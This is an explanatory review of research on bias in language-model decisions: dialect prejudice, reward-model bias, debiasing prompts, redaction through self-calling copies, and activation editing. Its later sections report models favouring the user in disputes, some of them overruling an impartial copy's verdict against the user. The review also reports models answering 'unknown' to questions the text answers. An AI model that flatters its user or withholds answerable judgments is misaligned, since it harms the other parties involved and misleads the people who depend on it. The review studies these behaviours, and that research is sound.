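Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce bias by training a model on unbiased data marked as a reliable source. They also warn that a common prejudice can look reliable because so much other text agrees with it. In a further experiment, the tags were correct for 95% of the aliases, but false statements with the trusted tag still influenced the model more than true statements with the distrusted one. Similarly, if text labelled "unbiased" usually deserves the label, a model might learn too much from the mislabelled text.

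Training a model with tags can make it perform worse on prompts without them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) built 32 artificial grammars from five two-way choices. They trained models on strings of symbols from these grammars and put tags before half of the strings to identify some or all of the choices. Then they gave each model the start of a string, without tags, and checked whether it completed the string grammatically.

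| Choices tagged in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The tags had identified the grammar in use, so the models became worse at working it out from a few symbols. In terms of the mixture formula, they estimated the weights poorly. With longer prompts they caught up, and some overtook the model trained without tags. When the researchers supplied the tags during testing, these models predicted the next symbol much better.

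Artificial grammars are very different from job applications, but the result suggests that a label works most reliably when the prompt uses the same label as the training text. An employer usually doesn't know what labels a developer used, so the word "unbiased" in the employer's prompt may only resemble them.

An employer also doesn't control the whole context, because the applicant writes much of it. Castillo and colleagues point out that the weights in the formula depend on whoever writes the context, so they trained a model with a separate channel for instructions. The channel lists features that the coming text should or shouldn't have, chosen from 844 groups of patterns found inside another model. The part of the model that writes text can read this channel but cannot change it.

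Their larger model, with about 3 billion parameters, followed such instructions more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or direct changes to their activations. It also resisted hostile prompts that defeated those methods. A channel like this could keep a CV or a company description from weakening an instruction to be unbiased, but it would not settle what the instruction means, because the features still come from patterns in text.

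### Ratings as labels

In post-training, a rating serves as a label for an answer. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people could.

A rater who sees one application and one answer can object to an insult, a stereotype or an irrelevant reason, but cannot see how the model would have answered if the same application had a different name on it. A bias is a difference between those two answers, so reading either one alone may not reveal it.

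For example, suppose an interview and a rejection are equally defensible for each of 50 women and 50 men. One model interviews 25 of the women and 25 of the men, while another interviews all the women and none of the men. If a rater gives every polite, well-reasoned verdict 8 out of 10, both models average 8, so training doesn't push the second model to decide like the first. An answer that called women bad managers might get 1 out of 10, so training would soon eliminate such remarks without making the decisions fairer.

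This argument applies mainly to borderline cases. If an applicant is clearly qualified, a rater can give a rejection a low rating without seeing a second version of the application. A rater who saw hundreds of answers might also notice a pattern, but would have to tally the answers by the applicant's name or sex, and would need about as many cases as an audit does.

Raters can also teach a model a bias they don't notice. Suppose that in the example above they score rejections of women 7.5 instead of 8, because those rejections make them slightly uneasy. A model that interviews every woman will then score higher than one that treats the sexes alike.

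Reward models can also be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how these models scored texts in African American English and in mainstream English. The scores matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American English texts. The models often gave the mainstream texts higher scores, and they favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American English.

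### Opinions about race and reactions to dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that post-training can improve what a model says about a group without changing how it treats the group's members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each version into prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities that models gave to various adjectives. None of these prompts mentioned race. In a second set of tests, they asked the models about African Americans openly.

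When prompts mentioned African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for speakers of the dialect they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud".

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human ratings by comparing GPT-3, trained without them, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to +2. The score for African Americans rose from −0.22 to +1.05, but the score for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

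The models also judged defendants in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These figures show that the models reacted to dialect, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on a tweet. The models also matched African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs.

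Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. Their figures fit a simpler explanation equally well: training changed the models' answers to questions about race but barely affected their reactions to dialect. They themselves suggest that the difference arises because developers know about open racism and filter it out, but few look for prejudice against a dialect.

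The study only partly supports the argument about ratings. It compares one pair of models, which may differ in more than the use of feedback. A rater could also object to a single answer that called the person who wrote a tweet lazy, without seeing a translation of the tweet. The prejudice may have survived because raters saw few such answers, and more varied examples could correct that. The differences in convictions fit the argument better, because a single verdict doesn't reveal them.

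More recent studies show that the dialect penalty has persisted. All 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less employable. The difference in employability ratings was statistically significant for 14 of the models. The discrimination was much less uniform when names rather than dialect indicated race.

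*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing and found prejudice against African American English and a Nigerian vernacular. Each vernacular attracted its own stereotypes. Nigeria's more prestigious standard English had the opposite effect in some contexts, although its speakers have the same nationality and race as speakers of the vernacular. At least part of the bias therefore seems to depend on a dialect's prestige. It would still put many Black applicants at a disadvantage, because dialect acts as a proxy for race.

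An audit that changes only names can miss bias against a dialect. It might find that a model slightly favours Black names, while the same model gives lower scores to Black applicants whose dialect appears in an interview transcript.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, first separately and then together, and found more bias when they were judged together. So even if raters miss biases because they see one case at a time, a developer who uses a model as the rater can't assume that showing it both versions will make its judgement fairer. It would be safer to collect the two verdicts separately and have ordinary software check whether they match.

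### Training on pairs and training self-correction

One reply to the argument about ratings is that labels may reflect real fairness. Much of the text that people call unbiased describes procedures that treat people alike, such as removing names from applications. A model might learn from such text what equal treatment involves and apply it to a new case. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags that began as meaningless strings, and the model still learned to treat one as a sign of truth.

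But that model could compare the tagged statements with questions and answers about the same people. To learn in the same way what "unbiased" means for decisions, a model would need texts that show how similar cases turned out. Published audits contain that information, but an account of a single hiring decision usually doesn't.

A more practical reply is that developers can supply the missing comparison themselves, by running the model on paired inputs during training and penalising any difference between its answers. The penalty could be the squared difference in log-odds. For the CV whose log-odds were 0.85 with one name and 0.41 with another, that would be 0.44², or about 0.19.

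A model could also avoid the penalty by answering "yes" to everyone, so developers would have to reward accurate decisions as well. Pairs that differ only in names wouldn't teach a model to ignore dialect. The weakness therefore comes from rating answers one at a time, which developers can change only for the details they think to vary.

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to notice and correct biased reasoning. They first tested whether ordinary models could already do this by making them continue a line of reasoning that began with a stereotype, such as the claim that a chief executive needs dominance. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which suggested they were reconsidering. They usually went on to justify the stereotype anyway.

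Asking ordinary models to review their finished answers lowered their scores. Across eight tests, six of bias and two of general reasoning, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 77.5 to 64.0. Three other models lost between 6.5 and 9.5 points.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in three stages:

1. The model learned from examples to write an unbiased answer directly, and to turn a biased answer into an unbiased one when asked.
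2. Training raised the probability of the corrected reasoning relative to the biased reasoning, starting at the step where the stereotype appeared. It left the sound reasoning before that step alone.
3. The model practised on questions without answer keys. It revised a biased answer several times, and the researchers used the last revision as a training example if the conclusion had stopped changing.

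The trained model scored 81.7 on average, and 82.1 after reviewing its answers. In a separate check of 1,000 questions about social groups, errors fell from 89 before training to 26 after. The share of errors that involved a stereotype fell from 29.2% (about 26 errors) to 23.1% (about 6).

The second stage also included a term that Feng and colleagues call fairness. For each training example, let *r* be the margin by which the model has come to prefer the corrected reasoning. For a group of *B* examples, the measure is:

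J = (Σ *r*)² / (*B* × Σ *r*²)

Four examples with equal margins give J = 1, while margins of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 16 / (4 × 16) = 0.25. Raising J keeps the model from improving only on the easy examples. "Fairness" here means evenness across training examples, and a model could achieve it while treating equally qualified men and women differently.

*Self-Debias* shows that training can make self-correction useful where an instruction alone does harm. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because the researchers tested the model on benchmark questions rather than pairs of résumés. A biased shortlist of equally plausible candidates also contains no single wrong answer to correct. The third stage rewards stable conclusions, so a bias that survived every revision could pass as a correct answer.

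### Why recent models often favour Black and female candidates

When recent models show a bias in hiring audits, it most often favours Black or female candidates. Gaebler and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, suggested that post-training meant to remove the opposite bias had overcorrected. This could happen if raters scored answers one at a time and gave slightly lower marks to rejections of women and Black applicants, because their ratings would not show when the correction had become a new bias.

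Hofmann and colleagues found something similar in models' stated opinions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans more favourably than participants did in any of the human stereotype studies used for comparison, which ran from 1933 to 2012. But RoBERTa and T5, two older models that weren't trained on human feedback, did too, so that training can't be the only cause of such favourable descriptions.

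Pretraining text might also contribute. Post-training makes a model write like a considerate, educated professional. If people who write that way online are more likely to support efforts to increase diversity, the model may pick up their preferences along with their style. In the mixture formula, training for a polite tone would then also give more weight to text that recommends compensation, even if no rater ever saw a hiring decision.

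The bias could also reflect what developers want, or at least accept. A company whose model rejected Black applicants because of their race would face a scandal, so it might tolerate a small bias in the other direction as a safety margin. But its customers could face legal trouble for discrimination in either direction, which gives it a commercial reason to aim for no gap. The penalty for African American English also fits poorly with a deliberate plan to help Black applicants, though developers may not have tested for it.

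The remaining explanation is the prompt. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, race gaps were close to zero until the prompt included details about a real employer. One such prompt quoted text from Meta's careers page about welcoming "people from all backgrounds". The researchers suspected that this language, combined with instructions not to discriminate, led models to favour Black and female candidates.

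Researchers deleted the section of Meta's text on accessibility and engagement, which contained the passages about diversity, and kept the rest. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts, so that section was not necessary for the bias. The bias also had the same direction with text from General Motors, and with text from Palantir for a job in Texas.

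However, the prompt still contained other cues, including the company's name and phrases such as "Serve everyone". Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One expressly banned favouring historically disadvantaged groups, but the three models still had race gaps of 7 to 11 points under it. This makes it less likely that they were simply treating a request for fairness as a request to compensate, although mentioning such favouritism may also give more weight to text about it. Gaebler and colleagues had found their gaps both with and without a reminder of anti-discrimination guidelines, so gaps can also appear without instructions of this kind.

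Karvonen and Marks directly tested one version of the prompt explanation, and it failed. None of these studies directly tests whether post-training overshot, whether the preference came with an educated writing style, or whether developers intended it. To test for overshoot, a developer could run the same paired applications through one model before post-training and after each stage of it. A model without post-training may not answer questions reliably, but the developer can still compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Repeating a stage with different ratings would show whether the ratings caused the change. Finding out whether a developer intended the result would require the instructions given to raters and the company's records of its goals.

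## Whether a model can set a bias aside when told to

An employer who rents a finished model cannot retrain it to remove a bias. The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to leave race or gender out of the decision. Following this instruction doesn't require the model to report its bias. Early experiments suggested that such instructions work. In later experiments, they often failed when the prompt resembled a real hiring prompt, and they could change decisions in ways that comparing groups doesn't reveal.

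### What the instructions require

Christian and Mazor compared three instructions that sound alike but require different things. "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" limits the effect that race and gender may have on the decision. A model could comply by treating otherwise identical men and women the same, however many of them it approves. "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" concerns the process, because the model is supposed to reach its answer without using that information. Under the last instruction, the model must say what the decision would have been "if you didn't know" the person's gender or race. This is a prediction that a tester can check against the blinded baseline.

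Every token in a prompt enters the model's calculation, so the model can't literally ignore a word. An instruction might still reduce the word's effect, since any text in the prompt can change the calculation. In that case, nobody needs to know how large the bias was. Otherwise, the model has to correct its verdict, which requires the direction and size of the bias.

For the CV whose log-odds of an interview were 0.85 with one name, 0.41 with another and 0.66 with no name, the correct adjustment for the second name is to add about 0.26. A model that overestimates the penalty and adds 0.6 reaches about 1.0, which is further from the no-name baseline than the original 0.41 and gives the second name the advantage.

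Being wrong about the direction of a bias is worse. Most recent models favour women and Black applicants in hiring tests, while much of the text they learned from describes the opposite bias. A model that corrected for the bias it had read about would increase the advantage these applicants already have. Christian and Mazor make a similar point about people, who can offset only the biases they believe they have. Several experiments have found that models overcorrect, but none has yet shown that they do so for this reason.

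### Early successes

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models avoid harmful answers when simply told to. The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, and all had some post-training on human ratings. One test included questions such as who was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab, a grandfather or his grandson. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

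Ganguli and colleagues lowered the largest model's bias score by about 43% by asking it for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes. When they also had the model write about how to avoid bias before answering, the score fell by about 84%. They didn't define bias for the model, relying instead on what it had already learned about the word. They concluded that the ability to reduce bias when asked appears at about 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of feedback when they correct themselves.

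In another of their tests, which was closer to hiring, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a popular class and gives the student's race, sex, entrance exam score and grades. With no instruction, the largest model's probability of "yes" was 3 points lower for Black students than for otherwise identical white ones. When the model was told to be fair and reasoned before answering, the probability was 7 points higher for Black students.

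The same instruction could also have opposite effects at different stages of post-training. Without the reasoning step, the instructed model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of training on human ratings. The gap reached zero at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit them. A developer who tested only at 600 steps would have concluded that the instruction worked.

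In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested a range of instructions on Claude 2.0, using 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions. Without the instructions, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour, and disfavoured people over 60. Two of the most effective instructions reduced the average effect to about 0.15 in log-odds. One said that discrimination was illegal. The other, labelled "ignore", said that using protected characteristics was not legal, and told the model to proceed as though nobody had revealed them and to imagine the profile without them.

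An effect of 0.15 would raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.54. This increase is small, but many of the gaps that later audits reported as bias were no larger.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked how much the instructions changed the decisions overall. The decisions before and after had a correlation of about 0.92, which they took as a good sign. But a correlation doesn't change when every case shifts by the same amount. If an instruction added 2 to the log-odds of every decision, the correlation would be 1, even though a 27% chance of approval would become 73%. The original decisions were also biased, so matching them is not quite the right goal.

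Christian and Mazor later rebuilt these scenarios because their wording was uneven. Of 1,890 sets that should have differed only in race, 1,729 also differed in other ways, so some of the measured bias may have been a reaction to the wording.

### Answering "unknown"

A model can lower its score on a stereotype test by becoming reluctant to answer. The test that Ganguli's team used also has versions where the text supplies the answer, for example by adding that the grandson was struggling with the app. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three older models on both versions in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*. The table compares the models' accuracy with no special prompt and after a prompt that had them reason about avoiding bias.

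| Model | Answer missing from the text: before → after | Answer given in the text: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% → 98% | 89% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% → 85% | 77% → 37% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 45% → 62% | 44% → 33% |

The models improved on questions where "unknown" was the correct answer and got worse on the others. Mistral answered "unknown" to 54% of the questions whose answers were in the text, up from 13%. When asked to judge whether answers were biased, Llama2 labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased, which suggests it was reacting to the mention of social groups.

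This criticism applies less to Ganguli and colleagues, whose models remained accurate on answerable questions under every instruction. It still matters for hiring, because the employer's software requires a yes or a no. A model that has learned to be careful by declining to answer then has no neutral option, so its caution has to push the verdict toward yes or no.

### Adding a real employer

Karvonen and Marks first confirmed that instructions seem to work in simple tests. They used up to 120 real résumés from information technology, gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and had models decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

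1. A short reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A warning adapted from Tamkin's team that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision in either direction.
3. Advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements.
4. A long statement in favour of neutral standards, with a warning against replacing one bias with another.

They then made the prompt more realistic by adding the employer's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows the average race gap across the four instructions for three commercial models, calculated from the paper's appendix. Where there is a gap, it favours Black candidates.

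| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details added | Details, with brief reasoning | Details, reasoning and top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 point | 9 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 points | 8 points | 0 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o | 1 point | 7 points | 4 points | 5 points |

The Claude row combines two models, Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two columns and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the others. Among the openly available models, Mistral Small 24B's gap changed most, from about 2 points to about 12 when the prompt included Meta's details.

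The realistic prompts also made the models more selective, which explains only a small part of the change. Selectivity matters because a bias of a given strength flips more decisions when more candidates are near the cutoff. But Claude 4 Sonnet's gap also grew in log-odds, from about 0.09 to 0.41, and that scale largely adjusts for differences in acceptance rates. The bias was therefore mostly absent in the simple test, rather than hidden by high acceptance rates.

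No instruction worked best for every model. When the prompt included Meta's details, the legal reminder left a gap of 1.3 points for GPT-4o but 11.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The long statement about neutrality left a gap of 11.3 points for Gemini. An employer who finds a wording that works would therefore have to test it again after changing the model, and probably after changing the job description too.

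Having the models write a sentence or two of reasoning had an equally unstable effect. Karvonen and Marks write that the bias disappeared when the models reasoned and returned when the top-10% rule was added. Their appendix supports this for Gemini, but even before the rule was added, GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by about 3 to 5 points under each of the four instructions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in a Singaporean setting, also found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and might increase it in some models.

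The instructions didn't prevent bias based on a proxy either. In one experiment, the résumés had no names but listed membership of a university's alumni network. The four open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory by 1 to 13 points, depending on the model and instruction. Some of that preference could be due to differences between the universities other than the race of their students.

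Because every prompt contained an instruction, these results can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the bias, had no effect or made it worse. The results do show that a near-zero gap in a simple test is poor evidence that an instruction will work in practice.

### Tests on newer models

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without an instruction, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired them with male and female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

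Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points without the instruction and 0.14 with it. The estimated change was −0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.068 to +0.021). The instruction may have had no effect or removed up to about two fifths of the gap, but it didn't remove most of it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

The models in *Automating inequality?* also barely responded when asked to be neutral, but they overshot when told to favour women. They could evidently act on an instruction about gender but couldn't adjust their judgments by the right amount.

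An employer might instead tell the model that it is a fair-minded expert. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They had five models, most of them several years old, suggest salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter without bias training and a senior expert with fairness training who used standard procedures. In both roles, all five suggested higher salaries for men, by 1% to 2.8%. The expert role made the gap larger in some models and smaller in others.

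The versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in names and pronouns, so Keita and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment with four of the models. When the wording was the same, male names and pronouns raised the suggested salary in three models playing the recruiter but in only one playing the expert. The expert role may have weakened the effect of names and pronouns but not the effect of words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The expert also differed from the recruiter in experience and method, so the fairness training may not have been responsible for the change.

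There is less evidence on the newest models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* detected no demographic bias in GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, so it can't show whether either model could set a bias aside when told to.

### Smaller group gaps, stranger decisions

All these studies measure an instruction's effect mainly by the gap between groups. Christian and Mazor also measured how far each decision was from the blinded baseline. They used their 520 prompts on 65 decisions and required one-word answers. The table gives the average distance in log-odds, regardless of direction.

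| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the decisions further from the baseline. The one that explicitly asked for the blinded decision moved them furthest, more than doubling GPT-4.1's average distance. The instructions did mostly reduce the gaps between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three.

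The two results are compatible because an instruction can move everyone in the same direction. Suppose a model's blinded log-odds of approving a loan are −2, a 12% chance. With gender in the prompt, they are −2.5 for a man and −1.5 for a woman, so the gap is 1 and the average distance from the blinded baseline is 0.5. After an instruction to set the bias aside, they are +1.0 for the man and +1.2 for the woman. The gap has shrunk to 0.2, but the average distance from the baseline has grown to 3.1, and both applicants now have at least a 73% chance of approval instead of 12%.

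In the experiment, asking the models what they would have decided without knowing race and gender made "yes" much more likely, especially in cases they had refused when that information was hidden. A lender that checked only for equal treatment could miss that the instruction had also loosened its lending standards.

In some individual cases, the bias reversed. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by an average of 0.67 in log-odds, and it favoured them in all four racial groups. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95. In the same case, Qwen initially favoured women by 0.22, but it favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. These reversals are consistent with overcorrection, though the instructions may have changed the verdicts in some other way.

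GPT-4.1 also overcorrected on a different task. When it settled disputes between the user and someone else, it favoured the user by an average of 9.34 in log-odds. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other person by 5.94.

Christian and Mazor then tried a more elaborate instruction. They added a version of the case without race or gender to the conversation, as though the model had just written it, and told the model to consider only that version. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers. But the average distance from the baseline was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, still well above the distance with no instruction. The original version remained in the prompt, so the models could still see race and gender, unlike a separate copy that receives only the redacted text.

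A distance of 4.6 in log-odds can mean a change in probability from 50% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.99%, and the second change makes almost no practical difference. Some of the distance may also come from the extra wording rather than from race or gender. Adding the same instructions to the baseline, a single blinded prompt for each decision, would show how much the wording matters by itself.

The study covers only two models, both now old, and neither could reason before answering. A newer model that works through a case at length might predict its blinded decision better. But brief reasoning had mixed results in Karvonen and Marks' experiments, which is a reason to test this before relying on it.

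Distance from the blinded baseline also shows only how consistent a decision is with the baseline, not whether it is a good decision. If the blinded model would wrongly refuse a loan to someone who would repay it, an instruction that changes the answer to "yes" increases the distance but improves the decision. The 65 decisions have no known right answers, so the experiment can't show how often this happened. The distance directly tests only the instruction to answer as if the model didn't know the withheld information, because following that instruction means giving the baseline decision. A model told not to discriminate could comply and still move away from the baseline, as long as its decisions shifted by the same amount for everyone.

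## Hiding or removing the biasing information

A model told to ignore a surname has still read it, so the surname can still influence its verdict. If software deletes the surname first, the model's verdict is the blinded baseline rather than an attempt to imitate it, and nobody needs to know whether the model was biased, in which direction or by how much. This works only if the rest of the application doesn't reveal the deleted information, and it helps only if a fair decision doesn't require that information.

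### Asking a copy that has not seen the detail

Christian and Mazor let models arrange their own blinding. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer, a procedure they call self-calling. The copy starts with an empty conversation, so all it has to go on is the prompt:

1. The model reads the full case, including the person's race and gender.
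2. It writes a version without race and gender and sends it to the copy.
3. The copy answers "yes" or "no".
4. The model reads the copy's verdict and then gives its own.

According to its description, the tool could show how the model would respond without the earlier context. The description didn't mention fairness. The table shows how often the models used the tool under each instruction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
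|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 8% | 35% |

"Do not discriminate" is probably the closest to what an employer would write, but it had almost no effect. Unlike the last instruction, it doesn't tell the model to work out what the decision would be without the information, so it gives the model no cue to use the tool.

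The models' redactions were unreliable too. GPT-4.1 never explicitly included the person's race or gender in its calls to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of those calls when told to ignore the information and in 18% when told to answer as if it didn't know. Qwen left them in 78% and 65%, and sometimes included the race or gender outright. Some calls omitted the question, as though the copy had access to the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore obtained a properly blinded verdict in at most about 16% of its responses under the first instruction and 29% under the second.

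To test how the models would use a properly blinded verdict, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves. Both models followed the copy's verdict in the great majority of cases. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, and the final answers were closer to the blinded baseline than under any instruction alone. The models followed the copy less closely when the prompt contained no instruction about bias, so the tool worked best when combined with such an instruction.

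A short calculation shows how a bias could still return. Let *b* be the copy's probability of answering "yes". Let *f* be the probability that the model answers "yes" after the copy has said "yes", and *g* the probability that it does so after the copy has said "no". Then:

P(yes) = *b* × *f* + (1 − *b*) × *g*

Suppose *b* is 0.30, *f* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.05. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32, close to the copy's 0.30. The copy is not given the applicant's gender, so *b* is the same for men and women who are otherwise identical, and a gender bias can enter only through *f* or *g*. If the model overrules a "no" 20% of the time for women, *g* is 0.20 for them and their probability rises to 0.285 + 0.14, or about 0.43.

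When the redacted case was in the same conversation as the original, the models' answers were far from the baseline. GPT-4.1 said "yes" too often, and Qwen said it too rarely. With self-calling, the model doesn't have to imagine that it hasn't read the full case, because the copy that judges the redacted case never receives the original, and the first model only has to repeat the copy's one-word verdict.

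For the same reason, the success of self-calling doesn't show that a model has learned to control its bias. An employer's software could redact the case, send it to the model once and use that verdict directly, which would save computation and waiting time. Christian and Mazor suggest a related design in which the model redacts its own conversation and continues from the redacted version. The advantage of keeping the final step is that the first model can overrule the copy if it has a good reason to disagree.

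### When the model overrules its copy

Self-calling leaves a record of the redacted prompt, the copy's verdict and the final answer. Anyone can easily check whether the prompt still contained a pronoun and whether the final answer differs from the copy's verdict. Stated reasoning doesn't allow this check, because it can leave out the detail that influenced the model.

Christian and Mazor used this record to study favouritism towards the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates who disagree about when to wash up, and gave both sides' accounts in full. The first model received the accounts labelled "my side" and "their side". The copy received them labelled "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", with the letters chosen at random, so its prompt didn't show which person was the user.

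GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The paper reports 94% and 89% for Qwen, but it also reports an overall rate of 85%, which is lower than both, so these figures can't all be right. The difference between favourable and unfavourable verdicts was statistically significant under most of the instructions. Some favouritism therefore remained, but much less than when the models had only an instruction.

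The paper describes the models as "knowingly" favouring the user. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that models that could see an impartial verdict were less likely to follow it when it went against the user. The same bias that affects an ordinary answer could produce this pattern without the models recognising that the answer was unfair.

A single override does not prove bias, because the redaction may have removed a fact the copy needed. But if a hiring model overrules 20% of the copy's rejections for one group and 5% for another, an auditor knows which cases to read.

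The models were poor at using the tool on their own in these disputes. Qwen almost never called the copy. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of its responses, depending on the instruction, but often didn't give it enough information to decide. At least for models like these, software would have to call the copy instead.

### What a redacted application still reveals

Deleting names doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a copy that hasn't seen a name can still react to a proxy for race, as models did in the experiment with college alumni networks. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges by city and rough academic standing, pairing Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta. The models still preferred candidates from Howard and Morehouse, the historically Black colleges.

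Matching can't rule out every other difference between the colleges. Gender is an unlikely explanation, though, because Morehouse is a men's college and the same models tended to favour women.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* examines a wider range of clues. The researchers wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They then asked models to identify each candidate's ethnicity and gender. The models scored between 0.93 and nearly 1 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender, where 1 is perfect.

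Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, but its score fell to 0.13 when languages were also removed. It identified gender by combining several weaker clues. Its score was 0.47 with only languages, and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was added and 0.98 when hobbies were added.

Weak clues to an applicant's gender add up. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and the CV contains four independent clues, each twice as common among women. The odds that the applicant is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Deleting one clue reduces the odds only to 8 to 1, or 89%.

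The models could infer a person's group from the clues, and their choices also varied with those clues. Résumés associated with Chinese and white men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates worst. In a follow-up on four models, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and the Chinese-associated version won most often in every model, though none of the jobs required a language. The researchers chose stereotypical clues and put all four kinds in every variant, so the experiment shows that such proxies can matter but doesn't measure how much they matter for typical applicants.

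Ordinary wording can also be a clue to gender. In the résumé-writing experiment with 98 occupations, a program could usually predict gender even without names and pronouns. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) extends this kind of test to German, in which job titles and other nouns often mark a person's gender.

An employer could delete more, but proxies often contain relevant information. Removing the college may hide that the applicant has a degree, and removing languages would hide a qualification that a translator needs. Replacing "Howard University" with "a four-year university" keeps the type of school but hides which one it was. How much to delete depends on what the job requires, so no general redaction tool can decide it.

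### Editing activations

Another approach leaves the application as it is and changes the model's internal activations. The activations at each token are a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black people and texts about white people tend to produce points in different places, the line between their average positions gives a direction associated with race.

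Karvonen and Marks used this idea to edit four openly available models. They repeated the following steps for race and for gender at every layer, or stage of the model's calculation:

1. They ran the model on texts about each of two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled each number by how much it normally varies, and shortened the result to length 1. This gave a direction, *u*.
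3. They measured how far along *u* each group's average lay and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model later read a résumé, they moved every activation along *u* until it reached *b*.

For an activation *v*, the edit is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

The dot product *v* · *u* is the position of *v* along the direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

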